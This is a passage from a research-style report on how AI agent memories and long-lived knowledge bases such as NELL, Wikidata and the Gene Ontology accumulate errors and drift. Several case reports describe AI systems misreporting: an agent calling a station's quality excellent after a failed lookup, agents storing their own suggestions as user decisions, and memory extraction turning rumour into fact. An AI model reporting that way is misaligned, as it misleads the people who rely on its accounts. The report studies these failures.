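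Abolhasani and colleagues tested how often a similarity search of a graph built from an article could recover the article's facts. AutoSchemaKG scored highest, at 95.1%, although its entity names were long and varied. KGGen, which merges similar names, scored 63.6%, and OpenIE, which does not, scored 56.0%. The researchers attributed AutoSchemaKG's score partly to its names often copying stretches of the original text. These systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of merging, but the result shows that a graph can support good retrieval without short, consistent names.

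A strong model may not need a search if the whole memory store fits in its context window. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with up to 7,000 facts in the prompt, even when many of them were nearly identical. But the facts all followed the same format, so the test required finding a fact in a long list without having to recognize synonyms.

Similarity search also becomes less reliable as a store grows. In a small test in *Attention Is Not Retention*, it found five of six facts when the question was worded differently from the original statement. In a larger test with facts from Wikipedia, it ranked the right fact first 98% of the time with 100 facts in the store, 88% with 1,000 and 46% with 16,309. In the largest store, the right fact was still among the top ten 88% of the time, so a model that read all ten could often have used it. The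 search used a small embedding model. The decline came from the number of facts in the store rather than from synonyms, but a larger store also makes a fact with an unexpected name harder to find.

Crowding is worst when entries are almost the same, such as the payment terms of a thousand suppliers. *Facts as First Class Objects* reports that similarity search put the right entry first only 20% of the time on facts chosen to be easily confused. Switching to an exact lookup by subject and predicate raised this to 100%. But an exact lookup works only if a model can turn the question into the subject and predicate that the store uses, so it depends more on consistent names than similarity search does.

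Murshed's comparison of full and shortened names comes closer to a direct test, but it varied the names of people and other entities, not predicates. None of these experiments tested predicates directly by storing the same facts twice, once with consistent predicate names and once with varied ones, and comparing the answers.

The damage probably depends on the task. When an agent needs one fact, search can often find it even if it is stored under a different name, especially in a small store. Search helps less when the agent must list every supplier with long payment terms, because a search that returns the ten closest entries cannot produce a complete list of 200. It also does not help a program that replaces an old value only when the new one has the same subject and predicate.

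### Meaning drift and change over time

Researchers have measured meaning drift much less. It is harder to count because entries that use one name for two meanings look consistent. For example, invoice_due has two senses in the Norden store, but a count of distinct predicates would include it only once and so would not reveal the drift.

The software in Rajah's comparison of models has a field for marking relations that a text denies, so that "X never worked with Y" does not become "X worked with Y". DeepSeek used the field 21 times on the Wikipedia articles, and Llama never used it. Without the mark, the same predicate can stand for a claim and its opposite. This failure is related to drift, but it happens when the relation is written, not through a gradual change in what a name means.

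*Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents understand the same entry differently. Vadnere and Lonarkar gave 176 invented memories to models from three families and compared the interpretations. One example is a new deadline that depends on the client signing off. One model might treat the deadline as settled while another waits for the client's approval.

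Vadnere and Lonarkar tested whether rewriting each memory to spell out its conditions and emotional tone would bring the models closer together. The rewriting did not significantly change how much the models agreed about facts. Agreement about emotional tone improved slightly (p = 0.010), but this was one of six comparisons, and the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons would require p below about 0.008. They call the results exploratory. Rewriting memories this way would also make the models agree on whichever reading the rewriting model chose, even if it was wrong.

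The experiments on names also provide little evidence about drift over long periods. Zahn and colleagues used separate calls to represent sessions that might be weeks apart. Rajah and Abolhasani built each graph from a fixed set of documents. These tests show how much names can vary between models and, to some extent, between documents, but an agent that works for months also reads what it wrote earlier. It might reuse those names, so its vocabulary stabilizes, or it might keep adding new ones as its tasks and models change.

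## The record of long-lived knowledge bases

The longest experiments described so far ran for a few hundred updates, and few agent memories are old enough to show what happens over several years. Older knowledge bases have much longer records, and four of them are especially useful here: NELL, a program that learned facts from the web; Wikidata, a knowledge graph that anyone can edit; the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for describing what genes do; and the identity links that connect separate databases on the web. People and simpler programs, rather than language-model agents, wrote most of their contents, but all four grew through many small additions that usually looked reasonable at the time.

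### How NELL taught itself errors

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, in January 2010, and it was still running in 2017. It read web pages around the clock, stored facts from them, and used those facts as training examples for its next round of reading. This loop is much like an agent's memory cycle, although language models have since overtaken NELL's simple statistical methods.

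*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge et al., 2010) describes a 67-day run of NELL. The system began with 123 categories, such as cities and sports, 55 relations, and 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components then proposed new facts. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X", another searched lists and tables on web pages, a third looked at the form of the words, and the fourth inferred new facts from old ones. NELL stored a fact if one component was very confident or if several proposed it with less confidence. It then retrained the components on the larger store and repeated the process.

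One of its errors developed as follows:

1. The store listed "cookies" as a baked good, which is correct.
2. The phrase component found "cookies" in sentences about web browsers and learned that "X are enabled in" indicates a baked good.
3. It used this phrase to propose "persistent cookies", a kind of browser file, as a baked good.
4. The component that looked at the form of words had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it agreed.
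5. With two components in favour, NELL stored "persistent cookies" as a baked good and could learn from it in the next round.

The original entry for "cookie" was correct, but NELL stored words rather than the things they refer to, so it treated the biscuit and the browser file as the same thing. The name invoice_due caused the same confusion in the Norden store.

The system required two components to agree, but their agreement was weak evidence because both had learned from the same entry. If each component were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. Two agents that read the same memory can also confirm each other's mistakes.

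This early version of NELL never withdrew a fact after accepting it. Carlson and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 facts from each third of the run. The last column below gives the estimated number of errors among all the facts from each period, based on the error rate in its sample.

| Rounds | Facts added | Correct in sample | Estimated wrong facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
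| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

By the end, about 26% of the store was wrong, and half of the wrong facts were added in the last third of the run. The fall from 90% to 57% is too large to be sampling noise. The fall doesn't include stale facts, because the judges counted a fact as correct if it had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach.

Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later ones were harder to get right, and its mistakes led it to learn further mistakes. We can't tell from this run how much each contributed. A second copy of NELL that stopped learning after round 22 but kept reading would have helped separate the two. If its precision had fallen just as far, the harder facts would explain most of the decline.

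The decline also varied widely across the 14 categories and relations that the researchers checked separately. Entries for scientists stayed between 96% and 100% correct throughout. Accuracy for card games fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, as spam from online casinos produced entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". NELL added 2,472 supposed card games in the last third of the run, more than twice as many as in the first two thirds combined. Accuracy for cities fell from 92% to 80% but recovered to 96%.

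### What slowed the decline

NELL's designers linked its categories and relations with rules they called coupling constraints. For example, a beverage could not also be a city, and the relation between a zoo and its city accepted only a zoo and a city. Wrong facts often broke one of these rules, so NELL could reject them. NELL might have rejected "persistent cookies" as a baked good if it had also had a category for computer files that excluded baked goods.

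*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) gives some evidence that neighbouring categories help keep a category accurate. NELL's most confident entries were more than 95% correct for rivers and body parts, but less than 50% correct for machine-learning authors. Many of the people wrongly listed as machine-learning authors were computer scientists in other fields, and the researchers expected that adding a category for one of those fields would help by supplying counterexamples. But rivers are also easier to recognise than machine-learning authors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neighbouring categories.

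People corrected NELL too. In the 2010 run, they only approved or rejected the inference rules NELL proposed, which took a few minutes. Later, the researchers and visitors to NELL's website could mark facts as wrong. By November 2014 they had made 85,088 such corrections, roughly one for every thousand facts in a store that had grown to about 89 million facts with varying levels of confidence.

To test whether NELL's reading had improved, Mitchell and colleagues recreated ten versions of it from knowledge bases saved between rounds 166 and 886. Each version read the same web text, and the researchers checked its ten highest-confidence new facts for each of 31 categories and relations. Accuracy was fairly high at round 166, lower in the next several versions, and highest in the latest one, at 85%. People had made almost a third of their corrections in the 67 rounds up to round 166, which the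 researchers think probably caused the early peak. If so, the benefit faded once people made fewer corrections.

The 85% figure shows that a system learning from its own facts does not have to get steadily worse. But it covers only the most confident new facts, while the 57% from 2010 covers everything NELL added, so comparing them does not show that the store had recovered. NELL held only 2 million of its 89 million facts with high confidence in 2014, and 3.8 million of 117 million in July 2017.

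Some errors also lasted for years. NELL had learned that phrases ending in "layer" name positions in a sports team, so it listed "cloud layer" as one. The entry was consistent with the pattern that had produced it, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a system can detect only whether its facts are consistent, not whether they are correct.

### Disorder in Wikidata

People check Wikidata much more closely than they checked NELL, but it has also accumulated errors. It had 110 million items in July 2024, and its ontology is part of the same editable graph. Editors place items in the ontology with two relations. "Instance of" links an individual to a class (Douglas Adams is an instance of human), and "subclass of" links a class to a broader one (human is a subclass of person).

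Editors often confuse the two or misunderstand them. One entry listed "Bennifer", the nickname of a celebrity couple, as an instance of Jennifer Lopez, and another listed a man as an instance of himself. These errors can spread because a search for every member of a class follows the links through all its subclasses.

Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, report two earlier counts of classes that were both an instance and a subclass of the same class: 15,177 in early 2016 and more than 2 million about five years later. The count rose about 130-fold, but the error rate rose less because Wikidata also grew. Most of the later cases were in biology, so much of the increase may come from a few poor choices that editors or automated programs applied to many similar items.

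Patel-Schneider and Doğan's figures also suggest that errors cluster. In June 2024 they found 3.8 million pairs of classes with conflicting links, even after removing pairs that would disappear once others were fixed. These pairs involved only 6,379 distinct classes at the upper end of the conflict, and almost half of those classes had just one item causing the problem.

In July 2024 they broke 113 loops in which an item was wrongly an instance of itself, and fixed several smaller groups of errors. Another sign of trouble is a long chain in which a class has an instance, that instance has its own instance, and so on. After this fairly small number of edits, the number of classes with at least six such levels fell from 1,413 to 722.

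Another repair failed. The researchers found 3,159 chemistry classes on two levels of the hierarchy that should exclude each other, and removed a link that put them on the wrong level. The number of classes with this conflict still rose to 3,446, largely because a second route, through protein families, led to the same conflict. The user stored as vegetarian in three different ways posed the same problem. Other people kept editing Wikidata between the two counts, so the exact effect of even the successful repair is unknown.

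Patel-Schneider and Doğan attribute the disorder mainly to how people edit Wikidata. Editors can save a change that creates a conflict without seeing a warning, and many dislike anything that makes editing harder. The community also prioritizes adding information over correcting it. Different groups use the same classes in different ways, and several of the main repairs involved these mismatches, such as one between the people who describe combat vehicles and those who describe vehicles in general.

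### The WiCleanData repair

A more recent project, *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026), used language models to clean a copy of Wikidata. It reports that Wikidata has about 6 million violations of its type constraints, which are rules about the kinds of things a relation can connect. Many of the facts that break these rules are true. For example, Wikidata lists the film *The Mask* as a notable work of Max, an animal actor, but the rule for notable works did not allow an individual animal to have one.

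The repair had three stages:

1. For each link from a class to a broader one, three language models answered whether the first is a kind of the second and whether the second is a kind of the first. Two yeses meant that the classes were equivalent and two noes meant that the link was wrong. The majority view of the three models decided whether to keep, reverse, merge or cut.
2. A program simplified the type constraints by replacing several narrow classes with a broader one. "Human" and "animal actor" became "individual animal", so the fact about Max no longer broke the rule.
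3. The program imported only the facts that satisfied the new constraints.

The second stage repairs the rule instead of the fact, which could also be the right repair for Norden's two payment terms.

The resulting graph has 35,000 classes instead of 4.2 million, and the average number of routes from a class to the top of the hierarchy fell from 75 to five. It kept almost all of the 50 million starting entities, but only about 420 million of the 450 million facts. The researchers had already left out scholarly articles, links to outside databases and entities without an English label.

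The 30 million facts lost in the last stage are about five times the number of violations in Wikidata, so most of them probably broke none of Wikidata's existing type constraints and were removed because the new hierarchy gave an entity a different type or none at all. Peng and colleagues did not check how many of the removed facts were true. The remaining facts all satisfy the new constraints by design, but this does not make them more accurate.

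Their tests of usefulness gave mixed results. The cleaned graph was better for judging how similar two documents are and about as good for classifying entities. In clustering tests limited to entities in the graph, one measure rose from 0.62 to 0.72, but two others fell by more than 40%.

The models also judged one link at a time, which misses errors that appear only over several links. In the cleaned graph, for example, a book is a kind of communications medium, and each later link may look acceptable, but the chain ends up classifying a book as a kind of "state". WiCleanData is a separate copy, so it does not stop editors from adding new errors to Wikidata.

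### Changing answers from the Gene Ontology

Most changes to the Gene Ontology have been deliberate changes by experts. Biologists started it around 1998, and it now has more than 40,000 terms, such as "response to interferon-gamma". Curators and automated programs annotate genes by linking them to the terms that describe what they do. The terms are the vocabulary of this knowledge base, and the annotations are its facts.

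Gillis and Pavlidis (2013), in *Assessing identity, redundancy and confounds in Gene Ontology annotations over time*, tested whether a gene's annotations in one edition were more similar to its own annotations in another edition than to those of any other gene. 3% of genes failed this test when the editions were one month apart, and 20% failed when they were two years apart.

If a random 3% of genes had changed permanently every month, about 52% would have failed after two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). The actual figure was much lower, which suggests that many changes were later reversed or affected the same genes repeatedly. *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact* (Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis, 2018) describes a heart-muscle gene that repeatedly gained and lost an automatic annotation for "apoptosis", a form of cell death, in 2007 and 2008. A curator-reviewed annotation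 replaced it in June 2008 and stayed until December 2017.

These changes affect published research. Biologists often use enrichment analysis, in which they take the genes that behave differently in a disease and look for terms that describe them more often than chance would predict. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology and its annotations* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) repeated this analysis for 104 sets of genes from 92 diseases, using versions of the ontology from 2004 to 2015. The genes in each set stayed the same, so any change in the results had to come from the ontology or the annotations.

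The researchers compared each result with one from March 2015. They measured overlap as the number of terms in both results divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical results and 0 means no shared terms. The median overlap was 0.27 with the 2004 ontology and January 2015 annotations, but at most 0.1 with the January 2015 ontology and annotations from 2010 or earlier. Old annotations therefore changed the results more than old terms did. Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues (2025) note in *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* that many studies do not separate the two effects.

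Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, but the Gene Ontology had no term for the response to interferon-gamma until March 2008. Until 2011, only 15 genes had the new term, and two of them were among the 967 genes in the influenza set. In 2012, the number of genes with the term rose to 87, and the analysis identified the response for the first time. The term was of little use for about four years because too few entries used it, and a new predicate in an agent's store could have the same problem if no one refiles the older facts.

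The low overlap exaggerates the instability, however, because growth in the ontology can lower the score even when every earlier term remains significant. The influenza analysis found four significant terms in 2004 and 112 in 2015, so even if all four had survived, the overlap would have been only 4/112, or less than 0.04.

Jacobson and colleagues dealt with this by also comparing unrelated gene lists. They analysed each of 2,573 published lists twice, once with the ontology from the time of publication and once with the January 2018 version. They counted a list as stable if its two results were more alike than those in 95% of the comparisons between unrelated lists. By this standard, 53% of the lists were stable. The share was 71% for lists less than ten years old and 38% for the oldest group, aged 12 to 16 years. A stable list's two results are still recognisably related, but a biologist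 might not draw the same conclusion from both.

Revisions can also improve a result that was incomplete. *A task-based approach for Gene Ontology evaluation* (Clarke, Loguercio and colleagues, 2013) looked for blood vessel growth, an expected process, in a study of brain tumours. The evidence was weak with the 2007 ontology and annotations (p = 0.024) and extremely strong with those from 2012 (p ≈ 0.00000001). The influenza result also moved towards established biology.

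Outdated copies may have done more harm than the revisions. Jacobson and colleagues report that DAVID, a popular tool for enrichment analysis, did not update its annotations for almost seven years. Its users could run new analyses on outdated annotations without realizing it, as can an agent that keeps its own copy of a shared store. The Gene Ontology itself is still maintained regularly. According to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, its curators review annotations and may change or remove them when they revise a term.

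### How identity links chain together

The opposite risk to vocabulary drift is treating different things as the same. The semantic web is a set of public databases that store facts as triples and use web addresses as names. Since each database has its own name for a person or place, publishers add "same as" links between matching entries. A link from one database's entry for Berlin to another's lets a program combine the facts from both.

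By definition, these links work in both directions and form chains. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. This saves publishers from linking every pair of names, but it also spreads mistakes. If one cluster has a names for one thing, another has b names for something else, and a publisher wrongly links them, the number of false matches is

a × b

One wrong link between two correct clusters of 1,000 names creates a million false matches. The risk also grows with the length of a chain, since one wrong link anywhere breaks it.

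In 2018, Wouter Beek, Joe Raad and colleagues published *sameAs.cc*, a collection of more than 500 million links from a large crawl of the web, each stating that two names refer to the same thing. When they followed all the chains of links, they found about 49 million clusters of names. The names in each cluster should all have referred to one thing, but the largest cluster, with 177,794 names, included Bolivia, Dublin, Coca-Cola, Albert Einstein and an empty string, so a program that accepted every link would have treated Einstein and Bolivia as identical.

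Several less obvious mistakes, such as linking a person to a page about that person or a city to the region around it, can connect Einstein to Bolivia without a direct link between them. The empty text suggests another cause, because entries with a blank field in two databases can appear to share a name.

Raad and colleagues also developed a way to find suspicious links from the shape of the network, without information about what the names mean. Names for the same thing tend to have many links among them, while a wrong link is often one of only a few between two such groups. Their method divides each cluster into closely connected groups and rates the weak links between groups as more suspicious. But a correct link can also be the only one between two groups, and a mistake that many databases copied can look well supported.

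An agent that links Norden with Norden Ltd runs the same risk. If it also links Norden to Norden Lines, an unrelated shipping company, every fact about either company can appear in answers about the other. Chaining makes this worse if each company already has several names.

### How far the record applies to agent memory

NELL is the closest of the four to an agent that learns from its own notes. A current language model would almost certainly classify "persistent cookies" as browser files, so that error is unlikely to recur. But the same process can begin with any plausible error, and in Zou's experiment a frontier model often stored details that were believable but wrong. Wikidata's main problem also applies to agents, since most of them can add an entry without checking its effect on the rest of the store.

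People maintained most of these knowledge bases, which is their clearest difference from agent memory. Experts define the Gene Ontology's terms, and thousands of volunteers can correct Wikidata, but an agent's store often has no one maintaining it. Agent memory may not decay faster as a result, because an agent can check every new entry against a set of rules, which volunteers rarely have time to do. However, agents that run on the same model may repeat one misreading thousands of times, whereas people's mistakes are usually more varied.

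Agents also write faster. The Gene Ontology's archive has roughly one edition a month and NELL completed about one round a day, while an agent may update its memory after every task. The number of writes probably matters more than the number of years, so problems that took years to develop in Wikidata could appear much sooner in a busy shared store. But NELL's precision fell over 242,000 new facts, and many agents will never store that many. The rate at which NELL lost precision, whether per day or per fact, can't be applied directly to them.

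Researchers could study these stores because the old versions were public. Jacobson and colleagues rebuilt 206 monthly versions of the Gene Ontology, and anyone can look up who made a change to Wikidata and when. Many agent memories are private. Some overwrite old entries without keeping a history, so even a company that owns such a store could not measure its decay afterwards.

Apart from the repeated gene analyses, which changed the ontology while keeping the data fixed, these histories each follow a single store over time without a comparison group. They can show that errors accumulated, and sometimes how one error led to another, but not how much each cause contributed or whether NELL would have done worse without its constraints. They may also be unrepresentative, because researchers tend to study stores that were successful enough to last, while neglected ones may have decayed faster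 and left no record.

Such a comparison would be hard to run on Wikidata, because a researcher can copy the database but not its community of editors. Agent memory is easier to test. A team could copy a store, give both copies the same series of tasks, and turn on a safeguard such as conflict checking in only one.

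## Audits and case reports from agent memories in use

In 2026, several developers and researchers read what had accumulated in the memories of working agents, a simpler approach than a controlled comparison.

### A personal agent with 10,134 entries

The most extreme result comes from a personal agent that ran for 32 days, from 23 February to 26 March. In *mem0-vigil-recall* (2026), the developer jamebobob reports that 97.8% of the 10,134 entries in its memory were junk. That leaves about 220 worth keeping in total, though the agent saved more than 300 a day on average.

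The agent ran on a modified copy of mem0, an open-source memory system from the company Mem0. The system extracts important facts from conversations, consolidates them and retrieves them later (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025, *Mem0*). A small open-weight model, gemma2:2b, extracted the facts for the first 20 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for the last 12.

The weak first model is a likely cause of the junk entries, but probably not the only one. If the agent saved entries at a steady rate, about 3,800 came from the Claude period. Even if all 220 good entries came from that period, 94% of its entries would have been junk. The rate may have varied, though, and if Claude wrote far fewer entries, the percentage that were junk could be much lower.

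jamebobob blames mem0's extraction step for most of the junk. The retrospective does not define "junk" and leaves the categories to a discussion thread, where other users disputed parts of the account. jamebobob's own changes to mem0 may also have contributed. By the time of writing, jamebobob had maintained 12 patches, had given up waiting for Mem0 to act on four proposed changes, and had abandoned the system. This history may have made the judgement harsher.

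The case shows that a store can fill within about a month with entries its owner considers worthless. It isn't evidence of how often this happens, because people whose agent memory works well have little reason to audit it or write about it.

The audit probably describes a design that Mem0 has since replaced, in which a model decided whether to add, update or delete entries. An outside code review, also titled *Mem0* and last checked on 30 May 2026, found that the open-source version now only adds them. Mem0's documentation confirms that when information changes, "both the old and new facts survive". Only adding entries avoids the damage that repeated rewriting caused in experiments, but it would keep both of Norden's figures, 30 and 45 days. Mem0 also offers a clean-up feature called Dream that retires outdated facts and merges duplicates.

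### Useless, false and self-generated entries

Junk entries can do different kinds of harm. A hundred copies of a trivial preference crowd the search results, but a single false entry can make an agent act wrongly.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved for 65 people, who donated their data. Users had explicitly requested only 4% of them, and ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share of explicit requests, 4.64%, in a set of 7,051 memory updates.

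GPT-4o then compared each of the 2,050 memories with the user's history. It classified 77% as stated by the user directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported memories may be correct, because GPT-4o had no access to users' uploaded files.

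These percentages are compatible with the 97.8% because they measure something else, and a memory can match the conversation exactly and still be useless. It can also have become outdated since the conversation, which this audit did not check. The participants were regular ChatGPT users from a crowdsourcing site, so the result may not hold for other users, let alone for other memory systems.

Extraction can also turn a doubtful claim into a firm one. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested an unmodified version of mem0 on ten pieces of hearsay, and mem0 saved eight. The paper's own detector flagged five of these eight as having lost their uncertainty. One source read "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". The saved entry stated as fact that Alice had been promoted to admin, and added an approximate date that was not in the source.

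With only eight entries, the true rate could be between about 31% and 86%, and the detector also wrongly flagged one of five well-sourced statements. Mem0's release notes mention a related fault, in which its prompts produced attributes that users had not stated. Similarly, if an employee wrote "I heard Norden may move to 60 days", an agent might store a 60-day payment term.

Other false entries come from the agent's own output. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) replayed conversation histories to two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and then read their stores. The agents had recorded some of their own proposals as if the user had confirmed them, and had stored some proposals without the conditions attached to them. For example, if an agent suggests always paying Norden on day 40, the employee never replies, and the agent records the suggestion as company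 policy, the next agent will treat it as the employee's decision.

ChatGPT's memories contain a weaker sign of such feedback. On average, 70% of the words in a memory also appeared in the same conversation or in earlier memories from it, and 84% did when the comparison included the user's full history. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* suggests that old memories may influence new ones. But people repeat themselves, and a longer text will contain more matching words anyway.

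Most reports of stale entries in everyday use are anecdotes. Bronsdon (2026), in the newsletter article *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes an agent that reported a vendor approval as pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it. A company that sells agent memory sponsors the newsletter, and Mem0 describes stale memories on a page that promotes its own remedy. Both sources have a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem, but controlled tests also find it. On the *HaluMem* benchmark, for example, systems including Mem0 and Zep made fewer than half of the required updates correctly.

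### Faults that the entries do not reveal

Some faults can't be found just by reading the entries. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion agent they had built. Nine of their colleagues used it for about a month. Lita stored facts about each user, observations about their habits, and notes about how it was itself changing.

When Lita made a new observation, a program was supposed to compare it with the existing ones. A match would raise Lita's confidence in the old observation instead of creating a duplicate. But the program split text into words at spaces, and the Japanese entries had none. Each entry counted as one long word and could match only an identical entry.

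As a result, Lita's confidence never rose for any observation about a user. It had room for only 12 observations per user and discarded 73.6% of those it made. Its notes about itself had the same fault.

The users could not tell that the mechanism behind Lita's understanding of their interests had never run. They rated that understanding at the midpoint of the scale, and they rated its memory of past conversations, which did work, above the midpoint. In April, Ikeda used a copy of Lita's notes about itself to write part of the questionnaire and did not notice the fault. The researchers found the fault four months later, when they checked the code and the log of every write.

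Fixing this ordinary programming error might not have been enough to make the memory work well. When Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the log with two other ways of matching entries, the results depended heavily on what counted as a duplicate.

*The Field Guide to AI Memory*, by MemoryPlugin, another memory vendor, describes a similar hidden fault in a search engine. Its developers meant to weight similarity of meaning at 70% and matching keywords at 30%, but similarity scores ran from about 0 to 1, while keyword scores usually ran from 5 to 30. So an excellent match in meaning scored 0.64 in total, and a mediocre keyword match 4.59. In a store with naming drift, such a search for Norden's payment terms would favour `payment_terms` and could easily miss `invoice_due`, even though its designers meant it to find both.

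### One machine bay with three names

When several agents share data, they can also diverge from one another. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, reports three ways in which this happened or could happen on an industrial analytics platform:

- **Tools:** The main access point offered four tools and a second one offered none, so two agents could answer the same question differently.
- **Definitions:** The platform did not ensure that agents used the same version of the factory's definitions. One agent could work from an old list of stations while another used the new one.
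- **Names:** Agents could enter any text as an identifier, so one machine bay could appear as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area".

The third is naming drift, and the second can produce meaning drift. In Chethan's example configurations, S1 is a milling station in an aerospace plant and a dispensing station in a drug factory. If a plant reassigned its station numbers, an agent with the old definitions could use a valid number and get data about the wrong machine.

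Chethan gives no rates for any of the three and reports no wrong answers that resulted from them. In a separate experiment on a simulated factory, a wrong name did lead to a wrong answer. An agent running on Qwen3-32B looked up quality problems at the bonding station under the name BOND-1, but the station's identifier was S4. The search found no records, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent, although it had the most quality problems on the line that week.

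The model invented 43% of the identifiers in a test with 72 tool calls. It invented none when it had to choose from the identifiers in the ontology, but the restriction guarantees that result, just as a fixed list of predicates rules out invented predicates. Chethan works for Siemens, which sells industrial software, and the paper recommends the design it tests.

### Wikis that a model maintains

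A newer kind of store resembles Wikipedia, except that a language model writes the pages. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed this design in April 2026. The model turns source documents into linked text pages and updates them as new sources arrive. People can read the pages, so the store is easier to audit than a vector database.

Saboia Moreira and Sweet (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, describe four projects based on their own template for such wikis. In one, two researchers were building a program that reads company websites and answers 20 questions about each company. Their wiki recorded that the program had answered all 20 in two experiments.

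One of the researchers later noticed an answer that cited "prior knowledge" as its source. The model had used what it learned in training instead of the website. The researcher then checked the two earlier experiments and found that the program had counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. Without these, the scores were 14 and 12. After a fix, both were 18.

The case shows how a store can hold a wrong figure that looks like a measurement, though the false claims came from a faulty count rather than from notes decaying. It also shows how provenance helps someone correct such a figure. The project had saved the reply to every question, so the researcher could recheck the old results without repeating the experiments. The check searched for hedging phrases, so it may have missed answers that the model took from its training without using one.

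Of the four projects, only this one had such an audit. The second was a plan for several coding agents to share a wiki, and the third used scripted videos to illustrate a tutoring system. In the fourth, a page in a researcher's wiki described a certain design as too rigid to compete, but experiments over the next three weeks contradicted this. The page stayed in the wiki with a note pointing to a new page that corrected it.

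Saboia Moreira and Sweet recommend keeping wrong claims in this way so that later readers can learn what failed. A competing design called LLM Wiki v2 overwrites them. Keeping them is risky because models in controlled tests often repeated an old value when it appeared beside the new one. A note on the old page reduces this risk only if the agent reads it, and a search that returns a single paragraph from the page may leave the note out. Saboia Moreira and Sweet have not compared their template with other kinds of store.

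### Repairs by code and by model

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a wiki system from Tencent that repairs its own pages. After each batch of documents, ordinary code fixes structural errors, such as links to pages that don't exist. Less often, a language model looks for errors that take reading to find, including contradictions between pages and claims that the cited source doesn't support.

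The system also keeps an "Error Book". When it finds an error, it records the likely cause and writes a rule to prevent it, such as never linking to a page that is missing from the index. It adds these rules to the prompt for later batches.

The researchers tested the system on three sets of 500 questions that require combining facts from several documents. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning off the Error Book and the repairs lowered the score by 0.034 to 0.040, for example from 0.739 to 0.699. Because they turned everything off together, the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the code, the model or the rules.

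Broken links and badly formed references made up 58% to 84% of the errors found, so fixing links could bring most of the benefit. Contradictions between pages made up only 2% to 7%, but their real share is probably higher, because the code could check every link while the system looked for contradictions only in samples of pages.

Both of Norden's payment periods would pass the model's check against sources, because each matches a genuine document. The experiments used fixed document collections, and Ming and colleagues leave stale facts to future work.

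Their wiki also sometimes lost small details when it turned documents into pages. The researchers think this is why it scored lower than HippoRAG 2 on questions about a single document (76.0% compared with 78.3%) in a different benchmark, even though it was the best system overall.

### Wrong pages with many links

Miteski (2026) argues in *Memory as Metabolism* that the links that make a wiki useful may also make its errors harder to remove. As agents write new pages that build on an old one, the old page gains links. Deleting it would then break the pages that depend on it, so Miteski recommends protecting it. He calls this protection "memory gravity" and points out that it also protects pages that are wrong.

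New evidence usually arrives one piece at a time. When a piece conflicts with a page that many other pages support, the system sets it aside as an exception. A wrong page can therefore survive even when the combined evidence against it would be enough to overturn it.

Suppose a wiki wrongly lists Norden's standing payment term as 45 days, and the payment schedule, cash forecast and supplier comparison all link to that page. An agent may dismiss a late-payment notice from Norden as a mistake, and may do the same with the second and third notices if it considers each one alone.

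Miteski proposes two remedies. The first is to hold new entries in a buffer and review them together, so that the three notices count as a pattern. This works only if the entries are independent. Three notes that agents copied from one email would also seem to support one another, just as NELL's components agreed because they had learned from the same entry.

The second is to suspend a well-linked page for a while and repeat the questions that used it. If the answers don't get worse, the page loses some of its protection, and if they improve, the system archives it. But the test could fail with a page like Norden's. The agent can't explain the cash forecast without the 45 days it is based on, so its answers may seem worse when the page is missing. A better test would compare the answers with events outside the wiki, such as whether Norden accepted a payment as on time. Miteski admits that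 how well the method would detect wrong pages is an open question.

The paper is a proposal without experiments, so its argument rests on plausibility and a few cases. NELL's "cloud layer" error lasted for years, partly because it fitted what the system had already learned, but the wiki page about the rigid design made a strong claim and was corrected within weeks. That wiki had only 48 pages, and its owner was running new experiments on the same question, which few users of an agent's memory will do.

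Links can also help with a correction by showing which other pages need checking when one is known to be wrong, as in a truth maintenance system.

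## Detecting decay with data-quality measures

People have found faults in working agent memories by reading entries, code or logs, which few teams can do every month. To catch decay early, a team needs measures it can recalculate as the store changes. Knowledge-graph researchers have proposed many. *Quality Assessment for Linked Data* (Zaveri, Rula and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 30 approaches and grouped their 69 metrics into 18 aspects of quality. Some aspects, such as licensing, hardly matter for an agent's private store, but five bear directly on decay.

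### Five measures of quality

The formulas below adapt those in the review to a store of facts, with invented examples.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct entries ÷ all entries | 188 of 200 entries are correct: 94% |
| Consistency | 1 − (entries in a conflict ÷ all entries) | 40 of 2,000 entries conflict with another: 98% |
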